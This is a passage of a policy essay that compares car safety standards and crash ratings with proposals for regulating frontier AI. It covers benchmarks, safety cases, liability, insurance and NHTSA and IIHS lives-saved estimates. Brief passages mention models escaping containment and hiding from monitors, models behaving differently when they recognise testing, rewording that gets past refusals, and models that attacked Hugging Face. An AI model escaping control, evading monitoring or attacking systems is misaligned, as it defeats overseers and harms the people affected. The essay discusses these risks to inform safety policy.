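MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good AILuminate grade means a system appears to carry no more risk than a reference group of accessible models, "not that it is risk free". The reference models are among the safest that MLCommons tested, but they are all fairly small, with fewer than 15 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells users not to rely on the benchmark alone. AILuminate also wasn't designed to test whether a model might deceive people or become difficult to control, two of the dangers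 that worry frontier developers most.

Few people who see "very good" in an advertisement will read those warnings. Car buyers misunderstand star ratings too, but an American who trusts five stars too much still gets a car that must meet every federal standard. California's law doesn't require a frontier model to pass any particular test.

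## Views that combine the two or reject both

The United States sets minimum safety standards for cars and also publishes star ratings, and some people think this combination works better than either part alone. In their view, the law keeps the worst products off the market, ratings reward makers who do more than the law requires, and the regulator raises the minimum once the ratings show what makers can achieve.

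In the earlier example of five makers, a floor of 5 and a rating each raised the average score to 6.2 on its own. If both applied and each maker made the larger of the two improvements, the scores would be 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 6.8. If the regulator then raised the floor to 6, the average would reach 7.2.

Ward holds this view of cars, and NHTSA comes close to it. When GAO reviewed the rating program in 2005, an NHTSA official stressed that the program was only one of many connected ways of saving lives, along with the binding standards. GAO didn't argue for combining ratings and standards, but its review shows how the two worked together and where they interfered with each other.

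### A minimum that follows the ratings

Minimum standards and public ratings need common measurements, because otherwise a regulator can't tell from the ratings how many products a higher minimum would remove from the market. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, had common measurements, since by 2005 its belted frontal crash tests for the two schemes differed only in speed.

The two schemes also have to be revised together, because if a regulator raises the minimum and leaves the rating where it is, makers have less to compete for. In car safety, GAO warned that raising the legal crash test to 35 mph would erase the difference between the standard and the rating. The rating was already losing its value, as over 95 percent of NHTSA's crash tests for it in 2004 earned four or five stars.

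The combined view recommends changing ratings before standards, but NHTSA also had a policy, which no law required, of changing the standards before considering changes to the ratings. In 2004 it proposed adding to the standards a test in which a car slides sideways into a pole, using more advanced dummies, including one the size of a small woman. The rating program had neither the pole test nor those dummies, and its officials were waiting for the outcome of the proposal before deciding whether to change the ratings.

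If standards and ratings rely on the same measurements, both can also miss the same danger. NHTSA's side test struck cars with a barrier about the size of a compact car, and its star ratings didn't count head injuries. IIHS used a taller barrier that resembled an SUV, and its ratings did count them. Of the 27 vehicles that received IIHS's worst rating, 21 received four or five stars from NHTSA. Some experts also told GAO that makers had stiffened the fronts of large vehicles to do well in crash tests, which may have made them deadlier to people in smaller cars. NHTSA's crash ratings at the time didn't account for collisions between vehicles of different sizes and weights. Combining standards with ratings probably works best when an independent rater runs different tests from the regulator's.

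The leading AI companies propose combining a minimum standard with something other than public ratings. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Lawsuits and stricter state laws would then push companies to exceed the minimum, as ratings do for cars.

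OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. The limits would presumably loosen over time, unlike a car standard, which rises as makers improve. OpenAI left open who would enforce them.

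OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability P to a text that it reads as N pieces, then:

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better, but the result depends on how the model divides the text. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in 10 billion. A model that divides it into 10 pieces has a perplexity of 10, while one that divides it into 20 has a perplexity of about 3.2, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Developers could fix this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per piece. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

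The AI blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. The body might agree on common measurements, but the industry would then be choosing the tests for its own products.

Some legislators think no set of tests is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. A ban would avoid arguments about which safeguards are adequate, but officials would still need a way to decide which systems are too powerful.

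### Regulating uses instead of models

Combining a minimum standard with a public rating doesn't help if both rely on a test that is a poor guide to how models really behave. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that current AI tests have this problem, and that neither approach can work until researchers understand much better how models reach their answers.

Their argument starts from a comparison with car crash tests. Engineers know what determines the result of a crash, such as the car's speed and construction, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models. A model can pass a test by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions without being able to do the task, and in the authors' experiment, trivial changes in wording made some models answer dangerous requests they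 had otherwise refused. The authors conclude that approval based on benchmarks would "falsely certify unsafe systems".

This objection applies to car tests too. Engineers can use physics to predict from a fast crash how a car will do in a slower one, but the cars that failed the IIHS barrier test had mostly done well in NHTSA's. A rating can be useful without guaranteeing anything, as long as safer products tend to score better. The objection is a stronger argument against a legal limit, because a model close to the limit could pass or fail depending on how the tester phrased the questions.

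Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses of AI in two tiers. The first covers high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, legal decisions and autonomous vehicles. A human expert would have to oversee the system, and auditors would examine what it produced in use. The second covers lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text, generating images and recommending content. Users would get clear warnings, like the labels on hazardous household products.

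Legislators could apply this system without understanding how any model works, and they wouldn't have to revise the tiers whenever a developer released a new one. Auditing real outputs also avoids relying on test questions that don't resemble real use, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a diagnostic system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, an auditor who checks 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to check about 30,000. If the developer replaces the model during the audit, cases from the old model no longer describe the product in use.

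The human overseer is the first check in this plan, but people who approve hundreds of correct answers tend to stop reading them. Stanovsky and colleagues recognize the danger of a "rubber stamp" and call for research on how to keep experts engaged. They don't say who would carry out the audits.

Their plan suits a hospital better than a frontier developer. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't use a supervised medical system or be deterred by a warning label. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no rule about approved uses would have covered them.

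### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers considered them.

A developer might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. Suppose the model escapes its closed environment in one run out of 100, and the monitoring system misses one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 2,000 runs. But a model able to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitoring system misses half of all escapes, one goes unnoticed once in 200 runs. A reviewer can challenge the assumption of independence, which wouldn't appear on a checklist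 of safeguards.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict, which makes it difficult to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

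The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would keep records of the model's activity that nobody could alter, attack their own containment to find gaps, and automatically pause a run when a serious alert required it. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company or its release. By November, however, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

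A safety case can address a danger that has no standard test, and it can apply before there is a product to rate. It also requires the developer to show that the system is safe, so inconclusive tests count against going ahead. But developers' arguments may have little in common, so buyers learn less from a safety case than from a rating.

The objection of Stanovsky and colleagues also partly applies to it. Some of the evidence comes from tests, and OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track whether models recognize that they are being tested. The objection applies less to other evidence. For example, if engineers cut a training cluster off from the internet, they can check that it is disconnected without predicting how the model will behave.

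Under OpenAI's guidelines, company employees are the first to check a safety case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another employee writes a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run. An internal oversight committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

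These procedures are sensible, but they depend on executives being willing to delay a product. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes how two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously.

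In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said it was still finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

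The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI's list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. Amodei's proposal would go further by giving independent evaluators inside companies the same sort of access as employees. If the government could also block a run, the safety case would become a process standard with an outside judge.

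### Liability and insurance

Under a liability system, a developer pays for the harm it causes. Suppose a release has a one-in-100 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. No regulator has to identify the right safeguard in advance, and the developer has a reason to look for dangers that no test covers. Liability also compensates victims, which neither a minimum standard nor a rating does.

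Amodei's plan would keep companies liable even when they comply with the law, so they would still have a reason to address new dangers before the government updates the rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar proposal, a draft Senate bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies. However, the draft would also override state AI laws, while Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules.

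The incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would refuse to buy a $200 million safeguard even if the safeguard was worth the money to everyone else. Thezvi also uses ability to pay as the limit, accepting some expected damage from AI training if it is "bounded well within OpenAI's ability to pay" and OpenAI does pay.

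Compulsory insurance would make more money available for claims and give an insurer a reason to check the developer's work before anything went wrong. If one developer has a 2 percent annual chance of a $500 million claim and another has a 0.5 percent chance, their premiums would be $10 million and $2.5 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The riskier developer could therefore save $7.5 million a year by becoming as safe as the other. But the insurer has to be able to tell which developer is riskier. Car insurers have data from millions of past crashes, and they still pay IIHS to test cars. An AI insurer would have far fewer claims to study and would probably need safety cases or ratings of its own. It would also cap its payouts, leaving the largest disasters uninsured.

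Courts would make the final check, usually after someone had been hurt. A victim might have to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer had been careless, which would be difficult without the developer's records. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a court to act before a disaster happens. He has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, so a judge may have to decide what counts as safe enough without a legal standard to apply.

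## How many lives standards and ratings have saved on the road

Supporters of minimum standards and supporters of ratings can both cite many lives saved on American roads. NHTSA announced in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. IIHS credits its crash-test ratings with saving 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For comparison, NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

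Lives saved can't be counted directly, so all estimates depend on what analysts assumed would have happened without the standards or the ratings. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that NHTSA acknowledges on its website that no database holds enough information for an exact count. The researcher in that article estimated the number to be in the millions.

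### NHTSA's method

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) explains NHTSA's method with an example in which 1,000 unbelted drivers die in head-on crashes with other vehicles. Their cars have 1960 technology, with rigid steering columns and no air bags. Earlier NHTSA studies had measured how much three later improvements reduce deaths in crashes like these.

| Equipment added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
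|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point belt, fastened | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

Together the three prevent 619 deaths, or 62 percent. This is less than the sum of their separate percentages, 79, because an air bag can't save a driver whom the belt has already saved.

Real records list the people who died, so Kahane had to work backward. He took the deaths in the federal census of fatal crashes, identified the safety equipment in each vehicle, and calculated how many people would have died without it:

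deaths without the equipment = actual deaths ÷ (1 − effectiveness)

For every 381 belted drivers who died in cars with air bags, the estimate without air bags is 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510 deaths. Without seat belts as well, it rises to 510 ÷ 0.58 = 879, and without energy-absorbing steering columns too, it rises to 879 ÷ 0.879 = 1,000.

The percentages are the strongest part of the method. NHTSA's analysts usually compared vehicles built just before a model received a feature with vehicles built just after, so the two groups differed in little else. In a conference paper also called *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane says he included a feature only if its effect on deaths was statistically significant. He also admits that the calculation involves a "leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people the equipment saved. He removed the newest equipment first, and a different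 order would have changed the number of lives attributed to each feature but not the total.

By this method, safety equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 through 2012. Kahane and his colleague James Simons later extended the estimates to 2019. This added about 249,000 lives and brought the total since 1968 to the figure NHTSA announced.

The number of lives saved also rises and falls with traffic, so it isn't a direct measure of how safe cars are. From 2007 to 2011, the share of would-be occupant deaths that safety equipment prevented rose from 51 to 55 percent. But Americans drove less in those years, especially in the riskiest conditions, and the number of lives saved fell from 30,312 a year to 26,098.

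### Seat belts and other causes

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved through 2012, or 54 percent. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies come next with 79,989, followed by frontal air bags with 42,856 and better door locks with 42,135.

Vehicle standards can require carmakers to install seat belts, but the belts save lives only when people wear them. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts in 1983, and more than 80 percent did by 2007, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). The largest gains came when states passed laws requiring people to buckle up. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, as millions of people started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

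The vehicle standard and the state laws therefore both helped save those lives. Belts saved far fewer lives than they could have while most people didn't wear them, and the state laws would have saved few if cars had come without belts. This is a reason to be cautious about any minimum standard for a product whose safety depends on how people use it.

NHTSA also publishes a lower, official estimate for belts, 12,174 lives saved in 2012 compared with Kahane's 15,485. The official estimate is the number of additional people who would have died if nobody had worn belts but the cars had stayed the same. Kahane imagined cars without any of the modern equipment, in which more people would have been in danger and belts would have had more deaths to prevent. Neither figure is wrong, but they differ by about a quarter, so readers need to know which assumption a quoted figure uses.

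Roads, drivers and medicine improved as well. From 1960 to 2012, deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile of travel fell by 81 percent. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles, including greater use of seat belts, reduced the risk by 56 percent and that everything else reduced it by 57 percent. The two effects multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19 of the original risk.

These two improvements happened at different times. Most of the reduction in risk from causes other than safer vehicles came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers were growing out of their most dangerous driving years, builders were completing many of the interstate highways, and, near the end of the period, the country adopted a 55 mph speed limit. The first federal vehicle standards arrived in the same years, but safer vehicles had reduced risk by less than 10 percent by 1975 because so many older cars were still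 on the road. A simple graph of the death rate would therefore make the early standards look much more effective than they were. Kahane's method avoids this mistake by adding up the effects of individual features instead of starting from the overall trend.

But the method assumes that nobody would have reacted to the extra deaths. By Kahane's figures, more than 61,000 vehicle occupants would have died in 2005 without the safety equipment, almost twice as many as did. He acknowledges that the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and that people might have bought different vehicles or avoided driving at the riskiest hours.

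### How much of the total belongs to the standards

In its announcement, NHTSA credited the standards with saving all 860,000 lives. The agency's own analysts, Simons and colleagues, credit the standards with only part of that total, because they count equipment that carmakers supplied voluntarily separately. The size of that part depends on how they define "voluntary".

The baseline for each standard is the model year in production on the September 1 before NHTSA published its proposed rule. The share of new vehicles that already had the equipment in that year counts as voluntary, on the assumption that it would have stayed the same forever without the rule. Suppose 30 percent of new cars have a feature in that year, 50 percent a year later, and all of them the year after. The voluntary share stays at 30 percent, while the share attributed to the rule rises from zero to 20 percent and then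 to 70 percent.

By this definition, the standards saved 552,174 lives, or 64 percent of the total. The analysts' annual figures for voluntary equipment add up to about 308,700 lives, which NHTSA wrongly credited to the standards in its announcement. The standards' share of lives saved grew from 18 percent in 1968 to 51 percent in 1986 and 69 percent in 2019. Simons and colleagues explain that the first standards mostly covered equipment many vehicles already had, while later ones took effect before a technology had spread very far.

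They also calculate that the equipment and the extra fuel that heavier vehicles burn cost just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars. The benefits were worth $17.3 trillion with lost quality of life included, or $3.7 trillion with only economic losses counted, such as medical bills and missed work. On the broader measure, equipment attributable to the rules accounted for 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits. It returned about $19 for every dollar spent, compared with $14 for voluntary equipment.

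This doesn't prove that regulators choose safety features better than carmakers do. The analysts often count the same feature as voluntary in some cars and attributable to a standard in others, and they assume that it costs the same and works equally well either way.

The weakest assumption is that voluntary progress stops on the day NHTSA proposes a rule. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, was in 17 percent of new light trucks in 2004 and 49 percent in 2007. NHTSA proposed its rule in September 2006, so the method attributes almost all of the later growth to the rule, although the technology was already spreading fast. In the example of the feature that starts at 30 percent, if carmakers would have reached 60 percent without a rule, the rule would account for 40 percent of cars, not 70.

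Other errors work in the opposite direction. A carmaker might install equipment early because it expects a rule, but the method counts any installation before the proposal as voluntary. Simons and colleagues also warn that some early equipment may not have met the final standard. In those cases, the rule forced an improvement that the method doesn't attribute to it.

Even the lives saved by voluntary safety equipment can't be credited to ratings. About 15,700 of them were saved from 1968 through 1977, before NHTSA crash-tested any cars for its rating program. Many of the safety features in 1965 cars followed voluntary standards that automotive engineers had written, and customers may have wanted some of the later ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, notes that state laws were the first to require seat belts, so some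 equipment that looks voluntary when compared with federal rules may have been compulsory in some states.

Ratings account for a small part of NHTSA's total. Kahane's model includes improvements that carmakers made to protect belted occupants in the agency's early rating tests, so when NHTSA announced the total, it credited the standards with some lives that ratings saved. But the agency never evaluated most later rating tests this way, including its own side test and the IIHS side test, so the total may omit lives that those tests saved.

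### The IIHS estimate

IIHS has tried to fill that gap with a June 2026 preprint, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). The paper covers five of the institute's crash tests, each of which rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It estimates how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles on the road had never risen above its starting level.

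They first compare deaths per registered vehicle:

effectiveness = 1 − (death rate in good-rated vehicles ÷ death rate in lower-rated vehicles)

Then they calculate the lives saved in each year:

lives saved = deaths × effectiveness × (good share now − good share at the start) ÷ (1 − effectiveness × good share now)

Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating reduces the risk of death by 47 percent, and the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from 10 percent to 90 percent. With 90 percent of vehicles rated good, deaths are 57.7 percent of what they would be if none were, so about 1,733 people would have died without any good-rated vehicles (1,000 ÷ 0.577). If the share had stayed at 10 percent, about 1,652 would have died. The increase therefore saved about 652 lives, or 1,000 × 0.47 × 0.8 ÷ 0.577.

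The estimates vary widely between tests. In the frontal tests, "overlap" is the share of the car's front that takes the impact, which is 40 percent in the moderate overlap test and 25 percent in the small overlap test.

| Test and year it began | Lives saved | Effectiveness with belts | Effectiveness without belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front, 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side, 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
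| Roof strength, 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Small overlap front, driver's side, 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Small overlap front, passenger's side, 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

The two oldest of these tests account for almost nine-tenths of the lives saved. The newer tests have had less time to influence the vehicles on the road, and they appear to be less effective. For the moderate overlap test, the researchers started counting in 1999, because carmakers needed a few years to learn about the test and respond.

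Vehicles with good ratings tend to be newer and to have other safety equipment. The researchers tried to keep that equipment from inflating the estimate by including only vehicles with frontal air bags. For model years after NHTSA had issued its final rules on side impacts and stability control, they also required side air bags and stability control, so that a good-rated car with this equipment was compared with lower-rated cars that also had it.

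The researchers tried several versions of this restriction. Applying it from the date of the proposed rules gave an estimate of 50,349 lives saved, applying it from the final rules gave 52,937, and waiting until every new vehicle had to comply gave 55,149. With no restrictions on equipment, the estimate was 54,887. They chose the version based on the final rules because it fell in the middle. They then calculated the figures for belted and unbelted people separately, since people in lower-rated vehicles were less likely to wear belts, and this reduced the estimate to 48,352.

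The results barely change with the choice of restriction, but none of the versions adjusts for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight. If cautious people prefer good-rated cars, some of the lives credited to the ratings were saved by caution instead. The researchers say their effectiveness figures are mostly close to those in earlier studies that did adjust for such differences. Still, about 56 percent of the people they count as saved weren't wearing belts. The estimated benefit of the frontal rating is more than twice as large for these people as for belted ones, which may partly reflect something besides the car's structure.

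Schumacher and colleagues also admit that government ratings and federal standards may have caused some of the improvement. They argue that the timing points more to IIHS's ratings. NHTSA's frontal rating test began in 1978, so carmakers had many years to respond to it before IIHS introduced its own. When NHTSA added a side crash into a pole to its ratings for 2012 models, about 90 percent of the vehicles IIHS had rated already had a good rating in its side test. A roof that only just met the 2009 federal standard would earn a "marginal" rating from IIHS, so the standard can't explain why carmakers built roofs strong enough for a good one.

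Some of the limits would make the estimate too low. The researchers left out people whose belt use was unknown, and they couldn't count improvements to vehicles that IIHS never rated. They compared only vehicles that already had side air bags, so they may also have missed lives that the ratings saved by encouraging carmakers to install those air bags. The total also excludes any lives saved by IIHS ratings of headlights or of systems that prevent frontal crashes.

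A larger problem is that the researchers credit the ratings with the entire increase in good-rated vehicles. Carmakers would surely have strengthened some cars anyway, as they learned more about crashes or competed for customers. If the share of good vehicles in the invented example would have reached 50 percent without any ratings, the ratings saved about 326 lives, not 652. NHTSA's analysts make a similar assumption about their rules, so each organization estimates its own effect as if carmakers would have made no further improvements without it.

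### Why the two totals don't name a winner

NHTSA's total of 860,000 lives saved is almost 18 times the IIHS total of 48,352, but this ratio doesn't measure how effective standards are relative to ratings. NHTSA's total covers 52 years, compared with 26 for the IIHS total. Counting only the lives attributable to the rules from 1999 through 2019 reduces NHTSA's total to about 425,000, but the starting points still differ. NHTSA compares modern vehicles with those of the early 1960s, so its total includes every person saved by a seat belt in 2019. IIHS compares vehicles with those on the road when each test began, which already had belts.

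The totals also cover different technologies. NHTSA counts lives saved by brakes, stability control, door locks and many other technologies, including the lives of some pedestrians and motorcyclists. IIHS counts only people inside rated vehicles in the kinds of crash that its five tests simulate.

Analysts also cannot cleanly separate the lives saved by standards from those saved by ratings, because some people would have been saved by either one. Suppose 1,000 people a year would die in old-fashioned cars, a standard cuts deaths by 50 percent, and a rating cuts them by 40 percent. With both in place, 300 people die and 700 are saved. Counting the standard first credits it with 500 of those lives and the rating with 200, while counting the rating first credits it with 400 and the standard with 300. If the organizations behind the standard and the rating each compare their own policy with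 the old cars, they will claim 900 lives in total, 200 more than the two policies saved.

Carmakers had two reasons to install side air bags at about the same time, because IIHS began its side test in 2003 and NHTSA proposed tougher side-impact requirements in 2004. Neither organization's data can show which reason mattered more to a particular company.

The financial estimates are even harder to compare. Schumacher and colleagues value the lives that IIHS saved at $538 billion and divide this by the $600 million that insurers have given the institute and its sister organization, which gives a return of $897 per dollar. This leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger structures and side protection, and what their customers paid for them. NHTSA's analysts include the cost of the equipment and find a return of about $16 per dollar over the whole period. The IIHS figure therefore shows that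 crash-testing cars is cheap, but it doesn't show that ratings produce safety at a fiftieth of the cost of standards.

NHTSA and IIHS are also each evaluating their own work. Both publish their methods, and Simons and colleagues deserve credit for producing the split that undermines their agency's announcement. But each organization had to choose a baseline and chose one that makes its own contribution look large.

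In Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, Ward credited both regulation and consumer information for NHTSA's earlier total of lives saved. He was probably right, but we can't tell from Kahane's figures how many of those lives consumer information saved.

The estimates do support the rougher conclusion that standards and ratings have each saved many lives, because it is hard to find an assumption that makes either total small. If a third of the lives credited to the standards would have been saved anyway, the standards still saved about 368,000. If ratings deserve only half the credit that IIHS gives them, they still saved about 24,000.

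However, the IIHS figure measures what ratings added to cars that already had to meet federal standards. It doesn't show what ratings would have achieved if carmakers had been free to sell cars without belts or with rigid steering columns. The effect of ratings without mandatory standards matters more for AI models, which mostly don't have to pass any safety test by law, but neither total measures it.

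### Drivers who take more risks

Kahane assumed that people drive the same way whatever equipment they have. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption four decades earlier in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), arguing that federal rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. According to Robertson, Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the vehicles had offset the effect on occupants. Lave and Weber had proposed the idea in 1970, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, but Peltzman was the first to test it rigorously against the rules of the 1960s.

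A driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt may go a little faster or follow the next car more closely, and so may arrive sooner. The added danger also affects pedestrians, who get no protection from the belt.

Suppose 1,000 occupants and 200 pedestrians die each year, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent. If people drive as before, the equipment saves 400 lives. If they have 10 percent more crashes of every kind, 660 occupants and 220 pedestrians die, and the equipment saves 320 lives. Peltzman's general idea is plausible, but crashes would have to increase by 50 percent to cancel the benefit completely, which would require a very large change in how people drive.

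Later researchers disagreed about the size of the response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in data over time, but concluded that the direct effects of the safety devices "appear to swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) judged the response large enough to matter and predicted that requiring more restraint systems while relaxing speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly, though it acknowledged that its estimates were imprecise.

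*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests have found at least some offsetting, but that those tests relied on totals for whole populations. Such totals make it hard to separate more reckless driving from changes in who was driving, how far and on what roads. This is a particular problem for the period Peltzman studied, because baby boomers and new highways also affected road deaths in the 1960s and 1970s.

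Motor racing allows a closer look at individual drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. In the American NASCAR series, a mandatory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries but increased the number of accidents per race, according to a study quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Racing drivers win by getting as close to the limit as they dare, so they have far more to gain than someone driving to work from taking extra risks when safety improves. Even so, the NASCAR restraint left drivers much better protected.

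Peltzman now describes his original study as "a primitive piece of work" that gave a provocative answer to a good question. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he denies opposing seat belts. He says his critics accept that some response occurs and dispute only its size in particular cases.

Peltzman's argument seems to apply less clearly to ratings. He thinks people offset regulation because it gives them more safety than they would have chosen, but someone who picks a car for its rating has chosen that safety. A driver who has paid extra for five stars may still feel free to drive faster. The IIHS estimate would reflect part of any such response because it compares deaths per registered vehicle. If owners of good-rated cars crashed more often, the death rate in those cars would rise and the estimate would fall. The estimate would not include any pedestrians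 they hit.

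## How mandates and ratings spread particular safety features

The totals of lives saved combine dozens of safety features, which came into use in very different ways. Five of them have well-documented histories. The dates show whether a rule or a rating came first, and the share of new cars that already had the feature gives a rough idea of how much the rule could still add. In the last two columns, a year without a month is a model year, which starts around September of the previous year.

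| Feature | Rating or pledge | Rule proposed | Final rule | Full effect | New vehicles already equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal air bags | NHTSA crash ratings, 1978 | 1969 | 1984, then a 1991 law | 1998 | Almost none in 1984 |
| Side air bags | IIHS side test, 2003 | May 2004 | September 2007 | 2015 | 70% of cars in 2007 |
| Electronic stability control | IIHS safety awards | September 2006 | April 2007 | 2012 | 20% of cars and 49% of light trucks in 2007 |
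| Stronger roofs | IIHS roof test, 2009 | 2005 | 2009 | 2016 | Unknown |
| Automatic emergency braking | Carmakers' pledge, 2016 | June 2023 | May 2024 | September 2029, perhaps 2031 | Nearly all in 2023, but to a lower standard |

### Air bags

In 1969, NHTSA proposed requiring automatic protection, meaning equipment such as an air bag that works even if the driver does nothing. Over the next twelve years, successive administrations adopted the requirement, postponed it, suspended it and revived it. A 1977 version was to begin applying to cars in the 1982 model year, but the Reagan administration delayed it and then rescinded it in October 1981. Carmakers had planned to comply mostly by installing detachable automatic seat belts, which NHTSA argued might save few lives.

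Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring air bags, and it had never explained why it didn't. The ruling established that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to remove a rule, just as it does to adopt one, but it didn't order NHTSA to require air bags.

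In July 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule, phased in from 1987 to 1990 models, that still let carmakers choose between air bags and automatic belts. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws, which gave carmakers a reason to campaign for them. Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so the rule stood. In 1991 Congress required air bags specifically, in all cars by the 1998 model year.

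By then NHTSA had been publishing crash ratings for more than a decade, but the ratings had done little to spread air bags. According to Kahane's year-by-year tables, only 3 percent of 1989 cars had them. In 1990, when the rule first covered every car, the share jumped to 26 percent, while 40 percent had automatic two-point belts. Air bags then spread quickly. More than 99 percent of 1995 cars had them, three model years before the law required it, and the automatic belts had disappeared by 1997.

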